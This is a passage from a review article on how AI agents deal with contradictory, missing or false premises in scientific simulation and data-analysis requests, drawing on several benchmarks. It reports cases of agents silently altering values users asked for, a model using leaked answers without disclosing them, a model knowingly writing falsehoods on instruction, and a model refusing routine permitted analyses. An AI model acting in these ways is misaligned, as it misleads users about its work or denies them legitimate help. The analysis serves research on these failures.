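Developers of simulation agents have written opposite rules for such conflicts. *AutoFOAM* (Neelan and Seshaditya, 2026) describes an agent for OpenFOAM, a free program for simulating fluids. The agent's code checks whether the speed the language model supplies fits the Reynolds number and the fluid, and overwrites the speed if it doesn't. The rule is meant to catch speeds the model has invented, but it would presumably also change the engineer's 0.5 m/s to 1 mm/s. In *Foam-Agent 2.0* (2025), another OpenFOAM agent, the prompt for correcting failed runs forbids changing any parameter the user declared. The engineer declared all four values, so that rule would block every possible repair.

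### A benchmark of 1,142 faulty requests

*SCICONVBENCH*, which appeared in May 2026, is the largest test of how models handle contradictory simulation requests. It has 1,142 cases from fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. The request contains a contradiction in 572 cases and leaves out something the task needs in the other 570.

The developers started from sound problems in textbooks, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of simulation tools. They rewrote each as a clean reference specification with up to nine components, such as the geometry, the governing physics, the material properties, the boundary conditions and the solver settings. They then introduced a fault by hand, either deleting a detail or adding a statement that conflicts with another. Experts who hadn't written the faulty version checked that the fault mattered scientifically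 and had a clear resolution, and that the wording didn't reveal it. After a pilot, the team dropped cases that were trivial, too open-ended or easy for every model.

The model under test sees only the damaged request. It can ask a simulated user one question per turn, for up to 11 turns, and must finish by writing a specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from the reference specification. If the reference doesn't cover a question, the simulated user replies "Make a reasonable assumption based on best practices." The benchmark doesn't run any simulations, so it measures how well a model defines a task but not how well it carries the task out.

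One published case involves CalculiX, a program that calculates stresses in structures by dividing them into small pieces called elements. The user's description called for one type of element and a load in the y-direction, but the attached input file used another type and a load in the z-direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted both sides of each conflict and asked which was correct. The simulated user replied both times that the file was authoritative.

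### Final, grounded and silent resolution

A second model judges each finished conversation on three yes-or-no points, each scored 1 or 0:

- R: the final specification settles every planted fault.
- I: the final specification keeps the task the user intended.
- G: the model raised every planted fault with the user before finishing, as a question or a warning.

Averages of products of these scores give the benchmark's three main measures:

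- Final resolution rate = average of R × I
- Conversation-grounded resolution rate = average of R × I × G
- Silent resolution rate = average of R × I × (1 − G)

Because G is either 1 or 0, every correct specification counts as either grounded or silent, but not both. The final rate is therefore the sum of the grounded and silent rates.

Suppose the reference for the cylinder request has a speed of 1 mm/s. If a model asks about the conflict and then writes 1 mm/s, the resolution counts as grounded. If it writes 1 mm/s without first mentioning the conflict, the resolution is silent. If it copies all four original values, it hasn't resolved anything. When a request has several faults, a model that raises one contradiction but fixes another without mentioning it gets a silent resolution for the whole case.

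An agent can reach a grounded resolution without telling the user that the request contradicts itself. For example, asking "In which direction does the load act?" would count as raising the CalculiX conflict, though it doesn't reveal that the request gave two directions. On solid mechanics, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a grounded resolution in 91.8% of cases but explicitly flagged only 42.4% of the planted conflicts.

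### What the five models did with contradictions

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall on contradictions, with a grounded resolution in 82.7% of cases, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 66.4% and GPT-5.2 with 56.0%. The next table gives the results by field. The first number in each cell is the percentage of grounded resolutions, and the second is the percentage of silent ones.

| Model | Fluids | Solids | Materials | Differential equations |
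|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2 / 2.6 | 91.8 / 1.8 | 61.5 / 13.2 | 86.3 / 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.8 / 1.9 | 78.2 / 7.6 | 52.3 / 16.1 | 71.2 / 17.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0 / 2.6 | 72.4 / 11.2 | 47.1 / 15.5 | 42.5 / 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 / 9.7 | 59.4 / 16.5 | 52.3 / 15.5 | 0.0 / 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 / 5.8 | 25.3 / 30.0 | 21.8 / 25.9 | 63.0 / 6.8 |

Weighted by number of cases, the results by field average 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55.1% for GPT-5.2, which don't quite match the headline figures. The models rank in the same order either way, but the lower figure for Gemini is safer to quote.

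The two leading models swapped places when requests lacked information, with GPT-5.2 reaching a grounded resolution in 52.7% of those cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.7%. Evidently, a model that is good at asking for missing details isn't necessarily good at challenging the details a user has supplied. GPT-5.2 also asked many questions and hit the turn limit in 19.4% of the contradiction cases. In fluid mechanics, only about a quarter of its questions in those cases addressed a planted conflict. The rest weren't necessarily poor questions, since a request with a planted contradiction may also omit information.

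Four of the five models reached grounded resolutions more often on contradictions than on omissions. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, with about 27% on contradictions and 31% on omissions when the fields are weighted by number of cases. The difference is partly due to scoring, because a model gets credit only if it resolves every fault in a case, and the benchmark has about 1.2 contradictions per case but 3.7 omissions. A difference remains when each fault is counted separately. For solver settings, GPT-5.2 resolved 69.7% of the individual contradictions in conversation and 17.3% of the omissions.

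Across the five models, the final rate exceeded the grounded rate by an average of 14.7 percentage points on contradictions and 8.2 on missing information. By the definitions above, this gap should equal the silent resolution rate, but in most rows of the published results it is larger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on fluids, the grounded and silent rates add up to 67.8%, while the final rate is 84.5%. The published final rate probably leaves out the intent check, since only 67.7% of specifications in that row kept the user's intent. If so, the gap also includes specifications that removed the contradiction by changing the task. The silent rates in the table above average 13.2%, so the 14.7-point gap is still a fair guide to how often these models repaired a contradiction without raising it.

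Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on differential equations is the most extreme. It produced a correct specification in 31.5% of the contradiction cases but had no grounded resolutions.

### Do silent repairs show that the model noticed?

*SCICONVBENCH* describes silent resolution as "a confrontation failure, not a knowledge failure". It argues that leading models reach the same correct specification for the same planted fault and differ only in whether they tell the user. A model that silently reaches the right specification must have the necessary scientific knowledge, so its failure is in not challenging the user. Better instructions might get such a model to speak up, but they would do less for a model that never detected the conflict.

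However, a correct specification is weak evidence that the model noticed the contradiction. When a request gives two incompatible values, a model that overlooks one of them will sometimes use the right one. Similarly, an agent that returns the right data for the aspirin request may not have noticed the problem with the request.

The benchmark's own example of a silently repaired contradiction may not be a contradiction. The user asks for the steady temperature across a slab, "with no time dependence", using the equation ∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x², which describes how temperature changes over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperatures at its two ends, then wrote a specification with the steady equation, d²T/dx² = 0, without mentioning a conflict. But a physicist could read the request as consistent, because "steady" means that ∂T/∂t is zero, and putting zero into the user's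 equation gives the one Gemini wrote.

The test's format also discouraged the model from explaining its choices. The main prompt instructed it to output either a single question or the final specification and to keep its reasoning hidden, which left no natural place for a remark such as "I used the steady equation because the request ruled out time dependence." The prompt also instructed the model to choose the physically correct option if the user asked it to make assumptions. In the slab conversation, the simulated user answered all three questions by telling the model to make a reasonable assumption. Gemini could still have used one of its remaining turns to ask about the equation, but choosing the equation without comment was close to following the prompt's instructions.

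Sonnet 4.6's result on differential equations doesn't fit the confrontation account well. Its scores for raising faults were all zero and its score for question precision was blank, so it apparently asked nothing. If it had understood the contradictions but kept quiet about them, it should have produced correct specifications about as often as the other models. It did so 31.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% to 93.2% for the others. It also did far worse than the others on missing information in the same field, so those runs may have had a technical problem.

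All five published conversations come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can't show whether different models handle the same fault differently.

### Impossible mechanics problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested more directly whether models notice flawed problems. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one sound problem and one made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Two independent solvers checked every answer. The 14 models had no tools and no user to question, and the main prompt didn't warn them about flaws. They had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve" and could add an explanation.

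In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The mechanics make the beam's left end lift by 3.49 mm, while the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Four models responded in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the conflict and marked the problem "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest and marked the problem "solved".
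- Claude Sonnet 5 discussed the reading but took it as proof that the end stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the impossible reading.

Only the first two detected the fault, but a program that read only the status would have counted three of the four replies as solving the problem.

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 went on to answer a corrected version of the problem. The confrontation account seems to fit these models, except that their repairs weren't silent, and an engineer who read the whole reply would have learned of the flaw. The models explained the flaw when the format left room for prose, which suggests that some of the silence in *SCICONVBENCH* came from its output rules.

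Older models more often failed to detect the flaw. Sonnet 5 examined the relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion on 14 of the 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 missed 23. Only eight of those 23 replies stated the flaw, and five of the eight still gave numbers for a state that can't exist. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model in both studies, mostly showed no sign of checking the premise. It solved none of the sound problems in a separate set of 25 of the same types, so it probably wasn't able to check. The other *SCICONVBENCH* models came out before Opus 4.8, so they probably noticed some of the contradictions they silently repaired and never noticed others.

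The evidence on the recent models is limited. Eight of their 12 misses came from the beam problems, where ignoring the gauge is an obvious fix. AI raters decided whether each reply had stated the flaw, and no human checked their decisions. Results also varied between runs with the same prompt. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a fourth.

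Yang and Wang also changed the reply format for four Claude models. They replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell the models to look for flaws. In a side-by-side comparison with the original format, the new format raised Opus 5's rejections from 12 to 30 out of 30, and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the new format seems to have prompted it to check for flaws as well as report them. With the new format, however, Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the sound problems instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29.

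### How much the prompt and the judge matter

*SCICONVBENCH* bases its main results on a prompt that told models to look for contradictions and ask about them, an instruction few scientists include in a request. An appendix compares this guided prompt with an unguided one that doesn't mention contradictions, but only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the guided prompt, the model's grounded rate on contradictions was 18 points higher in fluid mechanics and 11 points higher in materials science, with smaller gains in the other two fields. The model silently resolved some contradictions under both prompts. On missing information, the guided prompt helped in fluid mechanics, but the unguided one did about as well or better in the other three fields.

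The unguided prompt was still very different from an ordinary request, because it told the model to ask whatever it would naturally ask before starting, and not to begin the task. An agent that is free to start work immediately might raise contradictions less often than the model did in either condition.

Three further checks used a sample of 80 cases, half of which contained contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the assistant in every case. The developers chose the sample to include fixed numbers of grounded, silent and failed outcomes, so its rates are useful only for comparing conditions.

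They first reworded the guided prompt in two ways. On the contradiction cases, the grounded rate was 47.5% with the original wording and 52.5% and 50.0% with the new wordings. Silent resolutions stayed between 20% and 25%. But both new versions kept the rule that the model could output only a question or the final specification, so this check can't show whether the rule caused some of the silent resolutions.

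Changing the model that simulated the user also made little difference. The grounded rate on contradictions was 52.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2, compared with 47.5% with Sonnet 4.6.

The judge is a bigger source of doubt. One human expert scored the same 80 conversations without seeing the automatic scores. The usual judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the expert on 87.5% of final resolutions but only 71.2% of grounded resolutions. Cohen's kappa for grounded resolutions was 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 agreed with the expert equally often, and Sonnet 4.6 slightly more often, at 76.2%.

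Judges can disagree even about a clear case. A simulated user asked the assistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to apply Bernoulli's equation across a hydraulic jump, where fast, shallow water abruptly becomes slow and deep. The equation assumes that the flow loses no energy, but water loses a lot of energy in a hydraulic jump. With the depth and speed in the request, Bernoulli's equation gives a depth of about 2.2 m after the jump, while the correct momentum equation gives about 1.5 m. Gemini pointed out the energy loss, and the user agreed to switch equations. The human expert and the Sonnet judge counted this as grounded, but the GPT-5.2 judge didn't, possibly because Gemini's next question was about something else.

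Agreement was lowest on whether the specification kept the user's intent (kappa 0.09) and whether the model gave an explicit warning (0.17). Several different changes can make a contradictory request consistent, and the expert's scoring guide counted a conflict as settled if the final version was consistent. Only the intent score therefore shows whether a silent repair was the one the user wanted. The silent resolution rate is reliable evidence that models often fix contradictions unasked, but weaker evidence of how often they choose the right fix.

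The benchmark can't measure how often models report contradictions that don't exist, because every case contains a planted fault. The models it tested are also now old. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since reused 40 of the cases with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to study how agents work with different kinds of researcher.

### Collider requests that lose a part

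*SCICONVBENCH* stops at the written specification. In *HEPLocalAgent 1.0*, Singh and Vempati (2026) followed faulty requests one step further, until a simulation was ready to run. Their agent sets up particle-collision simulations from plain-language requests, using language models that run on the researcher's own computer. The language model proposes a workflow, and ordinary code then restores any values it can recognise in the request, such as the collision energy or the number of events. The code also checks the workflow, writes the commands and shows them to the user for approval.

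This second stage helps with sound requests. In a comparison that reused the same model responses, it raised the number of correct workflows from 11 to 43 out of 47, after the team adjusted for differences in naming and formatting. The code made corrections in 36 cases, but the team couldn't separate the effect of restoring the user's values from that of the other steps.

The team also wrote 24 faulty requests that shouldn't have produced a runnable workflow and gave each to four models, making 96 cases. The agent stopped 39. The other 57 reached the approval stage, usually after the agent had dropped or reinterpreted part of the request or filled a gap with a default.

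| Type of request | Cases | Stopped | Reached approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Excessive computing demands | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Edge cases for the agent's own checks | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Ambiguous or incomplete | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Invalid simulation stage or energy scan | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Invalid particle or physics model | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Request to run the user's own code | 12 | 7 | 5 |

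Results were worst for contradictory requests. A user might ask for a total collision energy of 13 TeV from two beams of 7 TeV each, which add up to 14. Code that restores the user's stated values helps little here, because those values conflict. In *SCICONVBENCH*, by contrast, most models did better on contradictions than on omissions. One likely reason is that it used much larger models and a guided prompt with instructions to look for contradictions. The 12 contradictory cases came from only three requests, so the result could also depend on the particular examples.

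The most common failure among the 57 cases that got through was keeping the acceptable part of a request and discarding the rest (16 cases). In another 15, the agent reduced a scan over several energies to a single run. The agent missed a contradiction in 11 cases and chose defaults for an ambiguous request in eight. The remaining seven came from requests whose labels were debatable. Four of these involved a garbled particle name that all four models interpreted the same way, and three were very large jobs for which the software only issues a warning.

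In 17 cases, the change altered something the user had explicitly asked for. Singh and Vempati consider this worse than a visible failure because the simulation can run normally but produce results for a different problem.

The agent didn't reject any of the 62 valid requests that produced a usable response. It preserved the requested physics in 57 of them, while the other five reached approval with the physics changed. The zero false-alarm rate is less impressive given that the agent let most faulty requests through, since an agent that never objected would also score zero.

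These figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in practice. The team chose the faulty requests to be difficult, and the four models, from the Qwen and Granite families, were small enough to run on ordinary research computers. The agent also couldn't ask questions, so when it faced a contradiction it could only stop or carry on. Singh and Vempati make adding a clarification step a priority for the next version.

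The approval screen, which shows the full commands, is the last chance to catch a change. A physicist who asked for nine energies and saw only one might well object, but the tests didn't measure this because those with faulty requests ended at approval. Spotting a missing instruction in a finished list of commands is also harder than answering a direct question about it.

### An agent that stops and asks

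*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent that prepares simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. Before each run, ordinary code compares the prepared input with the request, and the agent can't accept the simulation if the two don't match. If a rule specifies the correction, the code applies it. Otherwise, the agent passes the input to a person. It doesn't silently replace a requested value with one that works better. When a request leaves a choice open, the agent either uses a preset default and logs it with the reason, or stops for clarification if it recognises the ambiguity and has no rule for it.

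The team adopted strict limits on repairs after a failure in an early version. The simulator had warned about a scheduled event, and the agent rewrote the whole input file to get rid of the warnings. The new file produced none because it no longer contained the event, which drove the calculation, and the simulator exited without computing any time steps.

The log records the defaults that the code supplies but not the values that the language model writes, so the model could still decide something the user left open without any record of it. The team's main comparison, 80 attempts at two sound problems, measured whether the agent built working simulations. It didn't test what the agent does when the user's instructions conflict.

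## False premises that the model's knowledge or the supplied data contradict

Some false premises contradict facts that a large model has read many times, unlike the identity of the drug CHEMBL5, which few people would expect it to remember. One example is the earlier request to model how penicillin attacks the influenza virus's cell wall. Other false premises contradict files that the user supplied and the agent has to read anyway. Both kinds should be the easiest to catch, but agents miss many of them, and the remedy depends on why they miss them.

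### Three explanations for a missed premise

An agent that sets up the penicillin model without comment may not know that viruses lack cell walls, may know this but fail to connect it to the request, or may notice the error and comply anyway because the user asked for the model.

The user gets the same output in each case. An evaluator can tell the cases apart by asking the model in a separate conversation whether the influenza virus has a cell wall, and then reading its reasoning on the original request.

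| Explanation | Answer to the direct question | Reasoning on the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Wrong, or different each time | Doesn't mention the missing cell wall |
| Knowing but not connecting | Correct | Doesn't mention the missing cell wall |
| Knowing but complying | Correct | Mentions it, then goes ahead |

The direct question needs a separate conversation because it would otherwise act as a hint. It also needs several wordings, since a model that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question will be right half the time.

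The reasoning record in this experiment can't prove that a model missed the connection, because a model may register a fact without writing it down. Changing the request would give more evidence. The evaluator could add to the request that influenza viruses have a fatty envelope and no cell wall. If the agent then objects, reluctance to correct the user probably wasn't why it failed to object before. Alternatively, the evaluator could add no facts and tell the agent that it may reject a request. An improvement would suggest that the agent had noticed the error before and complied anyway, but permission to reject is also a hint to check, as the "flawed" option seems to have been for Claude Opus 4.8 in Yang and Wang's test.

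If an agent never flags a false premise by luck, the three explanations combine as a product:

P(flags) = P(knows) × P(connects, if it knows) × P(tells, if it connects)

To flag a false premise, a model has to know the relevant fact, connect it to the premise, and report the conflict. A model that knows 55% of the relevant facts and succeeds at each of the other two steps 95% of the time flags about 50% of false premises. A model that succeeds at each of the first two steps 95% of the time but reports only 55% of the conflicts it notices flags the same share. A reference database would help the first model but do almost nothing for the second, because most of the second model's misses are conflicts it noticed and didn't report.

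The binding failures described earlier are an extreme case of knowing but not connecting.

Complying with a false premise isn't always a failure. Physicists assume frictionless surfaces and geneticists assume infinite populations, and neither wants the assumption corrected. An evaluator has to distinguish deliberate simplifications from mistakes, and the wording of a request doesn't always show which it contains.

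### Going along with a known falsehood

The clearest evidence that models knowingly comply with false premises comes from MASK. This test first elicits a model's belief, then checks whether the model will assert the opposite when a user message or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) pushes it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives results on 904 such prompts. Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models Anthropic had released since Mythos Preview in April 2026.

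The decline came from prompts in which the developer's instructions called for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 recognised in its reasoning that the claim was false but wrote the text anyway, partly because of the instructions and partly because it judged the result to be low-harm. The evaluator can see both the model's belief and its reasoning, so the answer can't be explained by a lack of knowledge or a failure to connect that knowledge to the prompt.

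The developer in MASK wants the model to make a false statement, while a chemist who gets a fact wrong would usually want to be told. MASK therefore shows that a recent model can knowingly go along with a falsehood, but not how often it would do so when the user is sincerely mistaken.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a separate false-premise test. Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card's results. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards.

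Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK, compared with 80.0% on the false-premise test. The gap suggests that models may accept a false premise within a request more readily than they obey an open demand to say something false, but the evidence is weak because the two tests use different questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, and the September card for Mythos 5.1 both include MASK but no separate false-premise test.

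An agent with wrong information may "correct" a true premise, so it also matters whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics to be answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score, correct minus incorrect answers, was about the same.

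### The wrong method for a real goal

A user can state every fact correctly and still wrongly assume that a particular method will work. Suppose a biologist runs a PCR, a reaction that copies DNA, and sees a product in the negative control, the tube with no added DNA. The biologist asks how many cycles to cut to make the product disappear. Fewer cycles might hide it, but the likely cause is contaminated reagents, which would affect the other tubes too.

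In what programmers call an XY problem, someone wants X, assumes that Y will achieve it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench*, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with university and industry partners in November 2026, contains 8,115 such questions. They cover programming and everyday tasks such as cooking and home repair, so they provide little direct evidence about laboratory work. The 1,557 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, are probably the closest to a scientist's requests.

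Another 6,272 questions came from WikiHow guides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a plausible misconception about each procedure and wrote a question based on it, with enough context for an expert to work out the asker's real goal. The remaining 286 came from other Stack Exchange forums and from hand-selected examples. For the forum questions, Ai2 used the accepted answer and the three highest-scored ones to identify the asker's real goal.

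Each model gave one reply per question. Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the reply contained a fix for the stated request, whether it contained a fix for the underlying goal, and which of the two it mainly addressed. On the Stack Overflow questions, the share of replies that mentioned a fix for the underlying goal was:

| Source of the answer | Mentioned a fix for the underlying goal | Difference from the human answers |
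|---|---|---|
| Top human answers | 67% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 8 points lower |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 66% | 1 point lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 5 points lower |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 4 points higher |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64% | 3 points lower |

By this measure the models look about as good as people, but their replies focused on the user's underlying goal less often. The share was 35% to 41% across the five models, with GPT-5 at 41%, compared with 55% for the top human answers. Between 47% and 57% of the models' replies focused on the method the user had asked about.

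GPT-5 mentioned the right fix in 71% of its replies and concentrated on the goal in 41%, a gap of 30 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the human answers. So in many replies GPT-5 had the relevant knowledge and included it, but a user might have tried several useless suggestions before reaching it. The table also contains weak evidence that a lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6.

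These scores can't show whether the models failed to detect that the user's method was wrong or detected it and answered the literal question anyway. Asking each model directly whether the method would achieve the user's goal would help distinguish the two cases.

The comparison also slightly favours people over the models, because the top human answers helped to define the underlying goal and so were likely to address it. Judgements about focus were the least reliable of the three measures. Two human reviewers agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about focus on 74% to 80% of 500 replies, compared with at least 97.5% on whether a fix was present.

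XYBench has no clean controls either, because Ai2 removed questions for which a literal answer would have been enough. A model that second-guessed every user would therefore lose no points, though it would frustrate a programmer who has good reasons for an unusual method.

### Defects planted in real data

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) did include clean controls. Its 203 tasks use public data from genetics and other life sciences, and in 79 of them an agent must judge whether a dataset is fit for use. The agent works in a Python environment with the data, its documentation and suitable software, but no internet access. The instructions are the same whether or not the team planted a defect.

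A file's description may name the wrong genome build (version of the reference genome), a false premise that the file's data contradict. The same genetic variant has a different position number in each build, so most of the file's variants appear to be in the wrong place. An agent can find the error by comparing the DNA letters listed in the file with those at the same positions in the named build.

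Another defect, which is harder to see, occurs when researchers measure RNA in single cells and loose RNA from broken cells gets mixed into the counts. Huang and colleagues illustrate how an agent could miss this contamination, take a gene's higher level in one group of cells as a marker of that group, and then propose that the gene drives the cells' behaviour. A laboratory might spend months testing that idea.

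An agent earned some credit for recognising a defect and more for diagnosing it correctly and taking suitable action, such as recovering the affected data. On a control with no defect, it earned full credit only if it accepted the data. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Handling planted problems | Judging clean data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
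| Kimi K3 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 25 |

Except for GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, the models handled planted problems fairly well. Most results for contradictory requests were worse. The task may partly explain the difference, because an agent judging a dataset is already looking for faults, whereas one running a simulation is trying to get it to run.

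### Sound data that agents reject

The scores on clean data are much worse. The eight models fully accepted the clean dataset in only 19 of 64 attempts. Astra, the best at handling planted problems, accepted one of its eight clean datasets, and Opus 5 accepted five.

False alarms at this rate would make the warnings hard to use. Suppose 10 of a laboratory's 100 datasets have a defect, and an agent catches all 10. If it accepted sound data as rarely as these models did on average, it would also object to about 63 of the other 90, so only about one in seven of its warnings would be right.

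The benchmark's overall score for data checking gives little weight to wrongly rejecting clean datasets, because only eight of the 79 tasks are clean controls. An agent that handled every planted problem perfectly but rejected every clean dataset would score about 90, higher than the leading agent, Astra, which scored 86.1.

Eight controls are also too few to rank the models on how often they accept sound data. If Astra and Opus 5 were equally likely to accept it, a gap as wide as five acceptances to one would still occur about 12% of the time. Huang and colleagues measured how consistent the models' rankings were across scientific fields, using a statistic that runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.125 when the rankings are random. It was 0.55 for detecting defects but only 0.15, barely above chance, for accepting sound data. The low acceptance rate across all the models is therefore more reliable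 than any comparison between two of them.

The faults the agents reported were usually real. Seven of the eight models had no recorded fabrication, and GPT-4.1 had very little. Real datasets have plenty of small irregularities, and an agent that treats one as disqualifying has misjudged how much it matters. Newer models may share this weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of specialists used Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concluded that the model was strong at literature review and computation but poor at judging which technical details were important.

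The same agents were less likely to question sound analyses than clean datasets. In another 102 tasks, they had to carry out an analysis and verify it. When nothing was wrong with the data or the tools, every model except GPT-4.1 scored between 72 and 90. Sol scored 90 on these analyses but 46 on clean datasets.

Claude Fable 5 often gave no judgement, answering only 108 of the 181 data and analysis tasks. The tasks it refused included routine work on public datasets, and four that all eight other models had solved perfectly. Anthropic's biology safeguards may be responsible, but Huang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

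### Problems that don't reach the conclusion

Some of the analysis tasks contain a trap in the software's settings. In one, the agent has to find the parts of the genome that carry H3K27me3, a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA. This mark covers long stretches, but by default the program looks for narrow peaks. It runs normally and produces a list that looks complete, but it splits the long stretches into fragments and underestimates the total marked area. No error message appears, so the agent has to know that the default doesn't suit this mark.

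Huang and colleagues scored recognising the problem separately from drawing a suitably cautious conclusion. Agents got full credit for recognising the problem in 425 attempts, but in 126 of those (29.6%) they got only half credit for their conclusion, because it didn't properly reflect the limits of the analysis. This share ranged from 19.4% for Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An agent might write in its notes that H3K27me3 forms broad regions and then report the marked area as though the measurement were complete. A reader who went straight to the result would be little better off than if the agent had noticed nothing. Some agents in *AgentAbstain* similarly mentioned a restriction and then did what it forbade. The usual test for detection would count both cases as successes because the agent connected its knowledge to the task, even though it did not apply that knowledge to the part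 the user relies on.

Anthropic found a related kind of omission in coding tasks. Its evaluators left the solution in the agent's working files, for instance in a newer version of the same software, and checked whether the agent disclosed the source in its final message. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The test shows a capable agent regularly leaving out of its report something it had plainly found, although no false premise is involved and a user may not mind where a bug fix came from.

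### Evidence against the agent's own expectation

The model's knowledge, which has so far served as the standard for judging the user's premises, can also be wrong. An agent will dismiss good data if it trusts its own expectations too much and accept a corrupted file if it trusts them too little.

The last 22 tasks in *DISCERN* test this with a version of the direct question. Each gives the agent a file of results and asks it to propose a hypothesis or explain why it won't. In some tasks, the results conflict with what most scientists would predict. The evaluators first ask the model what it expects, then show it the evidence, and count the case only if the evidence contradicts that expectation. Asking first establishes that the model held the contrary belief, which showing it only the evidence could not do.

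Kimi K3 followed the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92% of these cases, Opus 5 in 62% and Sol in 21%. Astra always declined to propose one. Each figure is based on only about a dozen cases.

It isn't obvious which agent behaved best, because in some cases the surprising result was really in the data. In others, Huang and colleagues had altered a well-known relationship, such as whether higher activity of a gene goes with more or less of a trait, and recalculated the supporting statistics to match. An agent that held back on the altered results was right to doubt them, although it couldn't have known this from the file. The team gave partial credit for declining with a good reason, which Astra often supplied. But an agent that always declines hasn't shown that it can tell a doubtful result from a sound one. Astra wasn't always so cautious. In a separate set of tasks on nuclear decay,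 it followed evidence that contradicted its expectations.

Older evidence suggests that agents more often err by sticking to their plan. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study by materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues. Their agents worked on chemistry problems such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools to run experiments, some simulated and some on real equipment, including an atomic force microscope. The team labelled each step of 619 attempts instead of marking only the final answer.

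The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the attempts and made an unsupported claim in 53%. They used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. The agents had just obtained the evidence they ignored, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they ignored it. Krishnan told Science News that an agent will stick to its hypothesis even when clear results contradict it.

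The 68% figure may partly reflect the length of the attempts, because an attempt with many steps has more chances to contain at least one lapse. Most current agents run on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but none of the study's three language models was of this kind. The hypotheses were also the agent's own, whereas a false premise comes from the user. An agent might drop a user's idea more readily than its own, or it might keep the user's idea too once it has built a plan around it.

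In one case from *DISCERN*, DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for a limitation in the data once other language models, acting as reviewers, pointed it out. It had proposed a mechanism involving two chemical signals near a gene called DUSP4. The reviewers noted that one measurement covered a much wider region than the other, so the data didn't show that the signals overlapped at the gene's starting point. DeepSeek then narrowed its claim and proposed experiments to test for the overlap, and its answer scored 95.7 out of 100.

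## When an agent should ask, and when it should check or proceed

Suppose an agent has opened the record for CHEMBL5 and found nalidixic acid where the user expected aspirin. It could stop and ask which compound the user wants. But a scientist who hands over a task usually hopes not to hear about it again until it's done, so the agent needs a good reason to interrupt. The argument for asking has four premises:

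1. The fault changes the result.
2. No lookup can settle what the user meant.
3. A wrong run costs more than a question.
4. The user can answer.

When one of these is false, the agent usually has a better option than asking.

### Objections to the four premises

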